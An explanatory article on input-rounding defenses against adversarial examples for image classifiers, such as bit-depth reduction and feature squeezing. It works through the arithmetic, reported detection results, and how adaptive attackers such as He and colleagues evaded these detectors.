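# Thermometer encoding, bit-depth reduction and feature squeezing as defenses against adversarial examples, and how they were defeated

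## What is an adversarial example, and what does rounding an image do to it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The standard case is a photograph with added noise too faint for a person to notice, which makes the network name a different object, often with high confidence. Input discretization defenses replace each pixel value with one of a small set of codes before the image reaches the network, which is meant to erase small adversarial changes. Three such defenses drew attention in 2017 and 2018. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour channel to fewer levels. Feature squeezing compares the network's output on an image with its output on simplified copies, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros in which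 the number of ones shows how high the value is. Their designers reported high robustness, but attackers who knew how the defenses worked then removed most of it.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the underlying weakness in 2013, and most of the proposed defenses have failed to fix it. After a decade of work, networks are still far less robust than human vision, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

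### How small is a small change?

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has one brightness value, or three in a colour image (red, green and blue), and ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 so they run from 0 to 1. Most experiments in this field use three collections of images. MNIST holds 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 holds 32-by-32 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes, which experimenters often shrink to 224 by 224 pixels. A CIFAR-10 image is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, and a 224-by-224 ImageNet image is a list of 150,528.

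An attacker with no limit could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, so the definition needs a cap. That cap is the perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make. Two ways of measuring the change matter here. If δ is the list of changes to the individual values, then

- the L∞ distance is the largest entry of δ, ignoring sign: max |δⱼ|;
- the L2 distance is the Euclidean length of δ: √(Σ δⱼ²).

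L∞ and L2 distance can rank the same pair of changes differently. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of 0.031 and an L2 distance of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both measures, which is larger than the first change in L∞ but smaller in L2. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance measure of this kind perfectly matches what people notice. The most common limit for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ distance of 8/255, which many papers write as 0.031.

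Papers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that no change within the budget can make it misclassify. Nobody can try every such change, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. They need strong attacks because a weak one makes any model look robust. The measured figure is an upper bound, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, and a better attack can only lower it.

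### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker has no access to the weights and may only be able to see the outputs. An adversarial example made against one model often fools another, a property called transferability, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists among the basic terms of the field. A black-box attacker can therefore train a substitute model, create adversarial examples against it, and use them on the original model.

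A white-box attacker may or may not know about the defense. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) calls an attacker static if they use existing methods and are unaware of any defense, and adaptive if they know the defense and design the attack for it. This distinction is important in much of the history of discretization, because a paper can truthfully report a white-box test in which the attacker has every weight of the network but doesn't know that the image is rounded first.

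### Why faint changes add up

The best-known explanation for adversarial examples is a piece of arithmetic, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy set out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Take the simplest possible classifier, a linear one, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Write x for the image and w for the list of weights, so that the score is w·x. An attacker adds a perturbation η, and the score becomes

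w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

The attacker wants to make w·η as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than ε. The best choice is η = ε·sign(w), which raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each of these changes increases the score, so if the image has n values and the weights have average absolute value m, the score rises by ε·m·n.

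For the same budget ε, the total change in the score grows with the size of the image. With an average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the score moves by about 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 47 for an ImageNet image. Larger models may have smaller weights, so the second figure is only an illustration. Random noise of the same strength changes the score very little, because its effects mostly cancel. If all weights have the same size, the typical total is ε·m·√n, or about 0.017 for the CIFAR-10 image, which is about 55 times less than for the aligned perturbation. This is why a network can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on a perturbation no stronger than the grain.

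Goodfellow and colleagues first tried this on logistic regression, a linear method. Their model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the error rate rose to 99%. They argued that deep networks have the same weakness because designers build them from nearly linear components to make them easy to train.

Researchers still dispute how much of the phenomenon this explains. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise directly.

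A network built from the usual components is exactly linear inside each of many small regions of input space, and the linear explanation predicts that an image and its adversarial version share a region. In practice they did not, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, which seems too strong, because the network's output can stay nearly linear along a path that crosses many boundaries if the slope changes little at each one. Carlini and Wagner found that the network's raw score for the target class rose almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9 over the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

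More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found no consensus on the mechanism and proposed superposition as the root cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes that linearity lets gradient attacks work and that the overlap between features determines which directions are sensitive. Which explanation is right matters little for rounding, because the argument below needs only that many small pushes in well-chosen directions sum to a large one.

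### Three attacks and one defense

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also from Goodfellow and colleagues, carries the linear recipe over to deep networks. A deep network has no single list of weights to read the signs from, so the attacker uses a gradient instead. The loss L is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is for the true label y, and its gradient with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. FGSM takes one step of full size in that direction:

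x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

With a budget of 0.25 this made one of their MNIST networks misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the allowed budget back to the budget's edge. The attack usually starts at a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The conjecture applies only when the attacker has a useful gradient to follow, which rounding can remove.

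The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the problem around. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the greatest damage, while Carlini and Wagner fix the damage and look for the smallest change that causes it. Their L2 version minimizes

‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ),

where f compares the network's raw score for the attacker's chosen class with the highest score among the other classes, and reaches zero or less once the chosen class wins. The constant c sets how much success counts against size, and the attack searches for a value that gives a small change that still works. The result is a distance, so this attack can show how much farther a defense forces the attacker to go. It made its name against defensive distillation, a defense that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded every time.

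Adversarial training is the main defense that does not touch the input. The defender attacks the model during training and teaches it the right labels for the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a game between two players,

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

in which the attacker picks the worst perturbation δ within the budget and the defender picks the weights θ that keep even that loss low. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. Progress since then has been real but slow. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists at 8/255 has 75.28% robust accuracy. It classifies 93.6% of unperturbed images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. A discretization defense that reports much higher figures at the same budget, with no adversarial training, deserves suspicion for that reason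 alone.

### Why rounding looked like a cure

Rounding takes little computation, needs no retraining, and seems well suited to removing the kind of change that FGSM and PGD make, a small shift to almost every pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that an 8-bit image already discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to a change below that precision. Coarser rounding extends the same reasoning from differences of half a level, which the file format can discard, to differences of eight levels.

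*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) argues that rounding an image limits the changes available to an attacker. A colour pixel can take about 16.7 million values at 8 bits per channel but only 4,096 at 4 bits, and people can hardly tell the two pictures apart. Rounding merges many different inputs into one, so the attacker seems to lose all the variation between them.

This operation is quantization: it replaces each value by the nearest of a few allowed values, and the result is still a number on the same scale. (Input discretization is the wider term, which also covers codes such as the thermometer.) To reduce a value x between 0 and 1 to i bits, Xu and colleagues multiply by 2ⁱ − 1, round to the nearest whole number, and divide by 2ⁱ − 1 again:

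Q(x) = round((2ⁱ − 1)·x) / (2ⁱ − 1).

### One pixel at 4 bits

With 4 bits, 2⁴ − 1 is 15, so the allowed values are 0, 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 1. On the 0–255 scale these are the multiples of 17. A pixel of 100 is 0.392 on the unit scale. Multiplying by 15 gives 5.88, which rounds to 6, so the network receives 6/15, which is 0.4, or 102 on the 0–255 scale. The table shows what happens when an attacker shifts that pixel.

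| Pixel in the image | Change by the attacker | Value times 15/255 | Rounded | Pixel the network receives | Change the network receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 5.88 | 6 | 102 | none |
| 93 | −7 | 5.47 | 5 | 85 | −17 |
| 108 | +8 | 6.35 | 6 | 102 | none |

The upward shift of 8 vanishes. The downward shift of 7, a smaller change, more than doubles.

Every whole number from 94 to 110 rounds to 102. Such a run of values is a bucket, and this one holds 17. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower any value from 94 to 101 far enough to land in the bucket below, and can raise any value from 103 to 110 into the bucket above. Only 102, dead centre, is out of reach. So the attacker can push 16 of every 17 interior pixel values to a neighbouring level, and each such push is a jump of 17. (The buckets at the two ends of the scale hold nine values each, eight of them within reach.)

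### Erased or enlarged

The general rule follows from the same picture. Let Δ be the width of a bucket, which is also the distance between neighbouring levels, and suppose a pixel is equally likely to lie anywhere in its bucket. Shift it upward by a fixed ε smaller than Δ. It crosses the boundary only if it started within ε of the top, which has probability ε/Δ. If it crosses, the rounded value jumps by Δ, and if it does not, the rounded value stays put. The expected change is

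(ε/Δ)·Δ + (1 − ε/Δ)·0 = ε.

Rounding turns a small change to every pixel into a large change to some of them, and the average change stays the same.

The average squared change, which determines the L2 distance, grows from ε² to (ε/Δ)·Δ² = ε·Δ. The figures below are for a shift of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Bits per channel | Distance between levels | Share of pixels that change | Average change | Root-mean-square change |
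|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.2 | 97% | 8 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 17 | 47% | 8 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 36.4 | 22% | 8 | 17.1 |
| 2 | 85 | 9% | 8 | 26.1 |
| 1 | 255 | 3% | 8 | 45.2 |

Coarser rounding leaves more pixels untouched and hits the rest harder.

In the linear model, an attacker who shifts each pixel in the direction of its weight still moves the score by ε·m·n on average after rounding. Random variation in individual pixels hardly matters, because the score sums over thousands of them. If the weights are equal in size and the pixel values are independent, the total shift for a CIFAR-10 image rounded to 4 bits is typically within about 2% of its value without rounding. At 1 bit, the typical deviation is about 10%. These figures are idealized, since real networks are not linear and neighbouring pixels resemble each other, but they show that rounding itself provides little protection.

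Experiments, mostly on values other than input pixels, have shown that rounding can either erase or enlarge a perturbation. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) describes erasure inside a network, where two different values fall into the same bucket and the adversarial effect disappears. *Feature Distillation* (2018) describes enlargement in JPEG compression, where rounding a coefficient can introduce a bigger error than the perturbation did.

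In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) fed 128 CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial versions to a network, rounded the outputs of its first layer to 3 bits, and compared the L2 distance between the clean and perturbed outputs before and after rounding. Rounding shrank the distance for small input budgets and enlarged it once the budget passed 3/255. Under the formula above, rounding should never have shrunk it. It probably did because the formula assumes evenly spread values, while that layer sets many of its outputs to exactly zero, which is an allowed level and so as far from a rounding boundary as a value can be. Black-and-white digits suit rounding for the same reason. The effect of rounding an input depends on the size of the shift relative to the bucket. Lin and colleagues considered input rounding effective because a shift of 8 out of 255 is small, but 8 is nearly half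 the 17-wide bucket of a 4-bit pixel.

So far, the attacker has shifted every pixel by the same amount. An attacker who knows how the image will be rounded can choose which pixels to change and by how much. Suppose 17 pixels have the values 94 to 110. Adding 8 to each moves only the top eight into the next bucket. The attacker can instead raise only those eight, each by the 1 to 8 steps it needs to reach the next bucket. A pixel at 110 needs only one step, which nobody can see, to raise its rounded value by 17. After rounding, the network receives exactly the same image as if all 17 pixels had been raised by 8, but the L2 distance of the perturbation is less than half as large.

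Xu and colleagues themselves described an extreme case, in which every pixel of an image is either 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees uniform grey, but 1-bit rounding turns the image into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. They said their full detection method would easily catch this trick, and they advised against using rounding alone as a defense.

Attackers were already used to accounting for rounding, since every image file rounds to 8 bits. Carlini and Wagner searched for adversarial examples using continuous values and rounded at the end, which slightly degraded the result. Where necessary, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time, which always worked. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) measured how much accounting for rounding during the attack helped on ImageNet. A 20-step attack that rounded only at the end needed an average L2 distance of 1.44. Rounding after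 every step, so that later steps could compensate, reduced this to 0.41, and adjusting the length of each step to allow for the rounding that followed reduced it to 0.35. All three versions succeeded on every image.

Rounding to 4 bits or fewer creates the same obstacle on a larger scale. It also makes it harder for the attacker to choose which pixels to change, because FGSM and PGD need a gradient to do this, and the gradient of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere.

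## How does feature squeezing use bit-depth reduction, and what did it report?

Feature squeezing uses rounding to detect adversarial examples, but takes its classification from the unrounded image. The grey picture from Xu and colleagues, with pixels of 0.49 and 0.51, defeats rounding when rounding is the only defense, but it is easy to detect if the network also classifies the unrounded version. The unrounded picture is almost uniform, while the rounded copy might show a crisp handwritten 7, so the two outputs will almost certainly disagree and the defender can reject the image.

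Xu and colleagues expected the same comparison to expose ordinary adversarial examples. The model should give nearly the same answer for a normal photograph before and after a mild simplification. An adversarial example depends on a precise pattern of small changes, so its answer should change if the simplification destroys that pattern. They called each simplifying operation a squeezer and used three kinds.

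### Three squeezers

Bit-depth reduction is the rounding described above, to 1 bit for MNIST and usually to 4 or 5 bits per channel for colour images. It treats every pixel separately, so it can remove a small change but not a large one, such as an attacker turning a black pixel white.

Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. Suppose an attacker turns one pixel white, so that a 2-by-2 window holds the values 20, 22, 25 and 255. The two middle values are 22 and 25, and the filter takes the larger, so the white pixel becomes 25. This removes isolated extreme pixels and mostly preserves the edges of objects.

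Non-local means takes the small patch around a pixel, finds similar patches in a larger area and averages them, which cancels out noise that differs from patch to patch. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues chose a version that compares 3-by-3 patches within a 13-by-13 area.

### From two outputs to one score

The last layer of a classifier, the softmax, turns the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Write g(x) for this list of probabilities. The score for one squeezer is the L1 distance between the list for the original and the list for the squeezed copy, which means the sum of the absolute differences:

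score = Σₖ |g(x)ₖ − g(x_squeezed)ₖ|.

It ranges from 0, when the two outputs are identical, to 2, when the network assigns all probability to one class for the original and to another for the copy.

Take a network that knows three classes, cat, dog and frog, and a photograph of a cat that an attacker has altered. The network outputs (0.05, 0.93, 0.02) for the altered photograph and (0.81, 0.15, 0.04) for a copy after median smoothing. The score is

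|0.05 − 0.81| + |0.93 − 0.15| + |0.02 − 0.04| = 0.76 + 0.78 + 0.02 = 1.56.

Rounding to 5 bits might barely affect the same photograph and give (0.10, 0.88, 0.02), for a score of 0.10. The defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so the joint detector takes the largest score over all its squeezers, here 1.56. This is above the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402, so the detector would reject the image.

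Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, choosing a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded. This makes the detector easy to set up, since it needs neither adversarial examples nor any retraining of the network. In use, however, a detector with three squeezers requires the network to process every incoming image four times.

The thresholds also show how much each squeezer changes the network's output on clean images. For 1-bit rounding on MNIST the threshold was 0.0005, so rounding hardly affected the output. For 1-bit rounding on CIFAR-10 it was 1.9997, so rounding must have switched the network from near certainty about one class to near certainty about another on about one clean image in twenty. A detector with that threshold caught only 1.3% of adversarial examples.

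A detector with a threshold above 1 can miss adversarial examples that only just succeed. Suppose the network gives one a probability of 0.51 for dog and 0.49 for cat. Even if it then classifies the squeezed copy as a cat with complete certainty, the score is only 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02, so any threshold above 1.02 lets the image through. Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks to produce high-confidence adversarial examples, because they thought a defender could easily reject low-confidence ones. This was reasonable for their networks, whose average confidence was 92% on CIFAR-10 and over 99% on MNIST, but their results give little evidence about such borderline cases.

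### The attacks

For each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they took a standard trained network and attacked the first 100 test images that it classified correctly. They used eleven attacks. Three were untargeted, which means that any wrong class counts as a success:

- FGSM;
- the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps and is essentially PGD without the random start;
- DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the network with a linear one and moves the image towards the nearest class boundary.

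The other eight attacks aimed for a particular wrong class and used four methods: the Carlini–Wagner attacks for L2, L∞ and L0 distance, and the Jacobian saliency map approach (JSMA), which also uses L0. L0 distance is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes. Each method ran once towards the next class in the list and once towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The MNIST results omit DeepFool because it produced unrecognizable images, and the ImageNet results omit JSMA because it ran out of memory.

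The attackers were static, meaning that they had full access to the network but did not know about the squeezing. Xu and colleagues acknowledged this and claimed no guarantee against an adaptive attacker, though they tried one adaptive attack on the MNIST detector. On their conference poster, they described the method as "not immune" to adaptive attackers.

### How well rounding repairs an image

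Before testing the detector, Xu and colleagues measured how often the network classified squeezed adversarial examples correctly. On MNIST, 1-bit rounding raised accuracy on the Carlini–Wagner L∞ examples from 0% to 100%, and lowered accuracy on clean digits only from 99.43% to 99.33%. Rounding worked here because most pixels in these images are nearly black or nearly white, and the attack changed them by at most about 0.3, while a black pixel has to rise by 0.5 before it rounds to white. Accuracy stayed at 0% on examples from the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, which changed only about 5% of the pixels, but by almost the full range.

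Colour photographs have many intermediate values, and rounding did much less for them. These are the results for CIFAR-10, as percentages of images that the network classified correctly:

| Squeezer | Clean images | All attacks | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner L2 (next class) | Carlini–Wagner L0 (next class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84 | 2.27 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5-bit rounding | 94.55 | 20.55 | 17 | 13 | 40 | 0 |
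| 4-bit rounding | 93.11 | 44.82 | 21 | 29 | 84 | 7 |
| 2-by-2 median | 89.29 | 77.27 | 38 | 56 | 87 | 88 |
| Non-local means | 91.18 | 53.00 | 27 | 46 | 84 | 11 |

Rounding to 4 bits lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and restored the correct label for fewer than half of the adversarial images. Median smoothing restored far more but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. Xu and colleagues did not consider the rounding results good enough for a stand-alone defense, even without considering attackers who adapt to it.

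They also compared 1-bit rounding on MNIST with adversarial training. Against PGD with a budget of 0.4, the adversarially trained network kept 14.84% accuracy, an ordinary network with rounding kept 87.60%, and the two defenses together kept 94.21%. The comparison favours rounding because the adversarially trained network was trained for a budget of 0.3, the attacker did not know about the rounding, and a budget of 0.4 is too small to push a fully black pixel past the cutoff at 0.5.

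### How well the detector works

The detection test used equal numbers of adversarial and clean images, with half of the data used to set the threshold and the other half used for testing. The main figures count only the adversarial examples that fooled the network.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezers in the joint detector | 1-bit, 2-by-2 median | 5-bit, 2-by-2 median, non-local means | 5-bit, 2-by-2 median, non-local means |
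| Detected by the joint detector | 98.15% | 84.53% | 85.94% |
| Clean images rejected | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |
| Detected by the best bit depth alone | 90.3% | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| Detected by the 2-by-2 median alone | 86.8% | 83.6% | 81.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the median filter accounted for nearly all of the detection. Adding rounding and non-local means raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point, and the rate for rounding alone never exceeded 44.6%. Rounding was the best single squeezer only on MNIST. The detection rates for combined squeezers are probably a little optimistic, because Xu and colleagues tried several combinations and reported the one that detected these attacks best.

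The detection rates behind these averages varied widely by attack. On CIFAR-10, the joint detector caught between 98% and 100% of the examples from each of the six Carlini–Wagner attacks, but only 55% of those from BIM and 21% of those from FGSM, the oldest and simplest attack in the set. On ImageNet, it caught 64% of the BIM examples and 43% of the FGSM examples. Each rate is based on about 50 images or fewer, so gaps this large are meaningful but differences of a few points are not.

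Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM escaped because they make larger changes than the more advanced attacks. That may be true of FGSM, but on CIFAR-10, BIM's average perturbation was smaller than those of the Carlini–Wagner L∞ attacks in both L∞ distance (0.008 against 0.012 and 0.014) and L2 distance (0.37 against 0.45 and 0.53).

The attacker's goal may affect detection more than the size of the change does. On both colour datasets, the three attacks with the lowest detection rates were the three untargeted ones. An untargeted attack can succeed by reaching whichever wrong class is closest, and a blurred cat may still look more like a dog than a lorry. Among the targeted attacks, versions aimed at the least likely class were never harder to detect than those aimed at the next class, on any of the three datasets. If this explanation is right, the headline detection rates depend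 a good deal on the choice of attacks, since eight of the eleven were targeted.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is also high for a system that mostly receives ordinary images. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, the CIFAR-10 detector raises about 58 false alarms for every attack it catches. Lowering the false-alarm rate means missing more attacks. Xu and colleagues lowered it to compare feature squeezing with MagNet, a detector that checks an image against a trained network's reconstruction of it. With 1.28% false alarms on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected 61.88% of successful adversarial examples, down from 84.53%, while MagNet detected 50.46%. With 0.40% false alarms on MNIST, MagNet detected 95.61% and feature squeezing detected 78.75%.

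### Later tests and use as a baseline

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, retested feature squeezing alongside seven other detectors. They used the original squeezers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, allowed about 5% false alarms, and again assumed attackers who did not know about the detector. All their attacks were untargeted. The average detection rate for white-box attacks was 94.61% on MNIST, close to the original result, and 43.9% on CIFAR-10, about half the original rate for that dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, it was 28.55%.

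Their detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell as the attack got stronger. Against PGD with a limit on L2 distance, it fell from 73.6% at a budget of 0.25 to 45.4% at 0.5. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 it was 8.2%, and at 16/255 it was 0.2%. The detector flagged 5.07% of clean images, so at the largest budget it was far more likely to reject a clean image than an adversarial one. This makes sense because PGD uses its whole budget to make the network as wrong as possible, and if the squeezed copies remain deep inside the same wrong class, the outputs that the score compares agree almost perfectly. A static attacker can therefore defeat the detector without trying to, by using the L∞ budget of 8/255 that has since become standard for CIFAR-10.

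Researchers still use feature squeezing as a baseline for new detectors, but the results are hard to reconcile. In *KoALA*, Li and Shoukry (2025) tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255 and reported detection rates of 100% for PGD, 5% for FGSM and 14% for Carlini–Wagner. In the original experiments, the Carlini–Wagner attacks were the easiest to detect. The gap described above could explain the low Carlini–Wagner rate if those examples barely cross the class boundary, but it is less clear why PGD became so easy to detect.

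By contrast, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) found in *Provable Adversarial Detection* that feature squeezing worked better against Carlini–Wagner than against PGD. It classified images as clean or adversarial with an accuracy of 86.0% for Carlini–Wagner, 74.4% for PGD and 60.9% for FGSM. Of the three attacks, it did worst against FGSM in both studies. Figures for feature squeezing mean little without the list of squeezers, the threshold and the strength of the attack.

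Some of the figures in such comparisons were probably taken from the original results rather than measured again on the network that the rival detector protects. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025), in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, list CIFAR-10 detection rates of 20.8% for FGSM, 77.4% for DeepFool and 83.7% for JSMA, which match the original results to the decimal. However, their figure for FGSM on ImageNet is 99.6%, while Xu and colleagues measured 43.4%.

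*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer questions about images. It uses a version of the joint score that measures how much the quality of the model's answer changes when the image is transformed. This version grades answers against the correct ones, so it can be used for research but not to detect attacks in practice, when the correct answers aren't known in advance.

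## Can an attacker who knows about feature squeezing evade it?

An adaptive attacker can evade feature squeezing on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though on MNIST this takes much larger changes to the image. The attacker needs an image that the network misclassifies in nearly the same way before and after squeezing, so that the score stays below the threshold. Xu and colleagues expected this to be much harder than fooling the network alone.

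He and colleagues tried to evade feature squeezing in 2017. Xu and colleagues were still developing the method and shared their code. Their short note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), had just reported detection accuracies of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against static attackers. He and colleagues attacked the squeezers one at a time and then together.

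### Getting an image past the rounding

To test rounding by itself, they attacked a network that sees only the rounded image. They used the Carlini–Wagner L2 method, which needs the gradients that rounding removes, and got around the problem by searching on one network and checking on another:

1. Add random noise to the original image.
2. Take one optimization step on a copy of the network without the rounding.
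3. Round the new image and check whether the network misclassifies it. If it does, save the unrounded version.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the optimization ends, then start again with different noise.
5. Keep the saved image that is closest to the original.

The optimizer gets no information about the rounding. It produces images that fool the network without rounding, and some of them also fool it with rounding. He et al. acknowledged that this might not always work, but it succeeded on every image they tried with 1-bit rounding on MNIST and 3-bit rounding on CIFAR-10. They drew 100 test images from each dataset and dropped those that the network already misclassified.

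Rounding raised the distortion the attacker needed. On MNIST, 1-bit rounding increased the average L2 distance from 1.38 to 3.86. On CIFAR-10, 3-bit rounding increased it from 0.214 to 0.945, but He and colleagues still described the changes as imperceptible. A distance of 0.945 spread evenly over all 3,072 values in an image changes each by about 4/255, half the usual budget of 8/255.

Median smoothing raised the distortion only slightly, if at all. A gradient can pass through a median filter because each output pixel is a copy of one input pixel, so He and colleagues treated the filter as part of the network. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.205 with the 2-by-2 filter and 0.214 without it. On MNIST, the 2-by-2 filter raised the distance from 1.38 to 1.57, but a 5-by-5 filter cut the distance to 0.612, making the attack easier. The 2-by-2 filter had detected nearly all of the static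 attacks that were caught on CIFAR-10, and Kaul and colleagues still used it as the only squeezer in their 2026 baseline.

### Searching among rounded images

He and colleagues also described an attack that works with rounded images from the start. For each pixel, it stores a probability for every allowed level and draws one level at random. With 1-bit rounding, a pixel might have a 90% chance of being black and a 10% chance of being white. The attacker adjusts these probabilities, which can change smoothly, unlike the levels themselves.

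The random draw has no useful gradient either, so the attack uses a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the draw with a smooth formula. If level k has probability πₖ, the technique adds random noise gₖ to log πₖ and computes

yₖ = exp((log πₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

When τ is small, one yₖ is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so the result is almost a single sampled level, but it still has a gradient. At each step, the attack checks whether the network misclassifies the sampled image and keeps the misclassified image closest to the original.

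This attack also succeeded on every image, but with larger distances. The table gives average L2 distances on MNIST. The last column is the distance from the original image to its ordinary rounded version, which is the minimum for any attack that produces rounded images.

| Bits | Search with restarts | Gumbel-softmax | Rounding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.86 | 7.49 | 2.57 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 6.38 | 0.92 |
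| 3 | 1.43 | 5.72 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 5.36 | 0.20 |

On CIFAR-10 with 3 bits, the Gumbel-softmax distance was 2.32, just above the minimum of 2.27 but more than twice the other attack's 0.945.

These distances are larger than the attacker needs, because the submitted image doesn't have to be rounded already. To turn a black pixel white under 1-bit rounding, the attacker only has to raise it just past 0.5, and every pixel whose rounded value hasn't changed can keep its original value. The network still receives the same rounded image. This would at least halve the 1-bit distance, to 3.75 or less, which is about what the search with restarts achieved.

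### Evading the joint detector

The detector that He and colleagues attacked ran the network on the original image, a rounded copy and a smoothed copy, and took the largest distance between any two of the three outputs as its score. Their attack followed gradients from the original and smoothed versions together, and included the rounded version only when computing the score after each step. It saved an image only if the network misclassified it and the score was below 0.3076, the threshold that had worked best for Xu and colleagues on MNIST at the time.

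The attack succeeded on every image, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, with 1-bit rounding and a 2-by-2 median filter, the adversarial examples had an average score of 0.209 and an average L2 distance of 4.76, a distance 23% larger than for rounding alone. On CIFAR-10, with 3-bit rounding and the same filter, the average distance was 0.601. Xu and colleagues had not yet set a threshold for CIFAR-10, but the adversarial examples had an average score of 0.168, lower than the clean images' average of 0.225.

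Oddly, the CIFAR-10 distance is also lower than the 0.945 needed to get past rounding alone. An image that passes the joint detector produces nearly the same output before and after rounding, so it usually fools the rounded network too. The first attack therefore probably missed closer adversarial examples, which the second attack found with the help of gradients from the smoothed version. If so, 3-bit rounding raised the necessary distortion by a factor of less than three, rather than the factor of more than four implied by the first attack.

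### Why combining weak defenses added little

He and colleagues tested whether combining several weak defenses could produce a strong one, and feature squeezing was one of their three combinations. Another was a group of networks that each specialized in some of the classes and voted on the answer. Their attack fooled this group on every MNIST image, using 81% more distortion than it needed to fool a single network.

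The last combination used three separately designed detectors on CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Carlini and Wagner had already found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that such detectors added little when the attacker knew about them. Warren He and colleagues evaded all three together by adding an "adversarial" class to the network's outputs and searching for an image that would be classified as any other wrong class. The average L2 distance rose only from 0.11 to 0.18.

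They suspected that combining the detectors helped so little because adversarial examples transfer between them. Examples made to evade one detector also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. One detector, which was designed to detect unusual activity in the network's last hidden layer, missed 92% and 96% of the examples made against the other two, while examples made against it evaded the others only about a fifth of the time. Transfer is therefore a good explanation for why adding that detector didn't help, but a weaker one for why the combination as a whole helped so little.

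### The reply from Xu and colleagues

In the final version of their paper, Xu and colleagues ran this attack on their own MNIST network and their updated detector, which had the same two squeezers but a threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the old one. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 68% when any wrong class counted as a success, to 44% when the target was the next class in the list, and to 24% when the target was the least likely class. The attack took about 20 seconds per image, roughly 60 times as long as an ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack.

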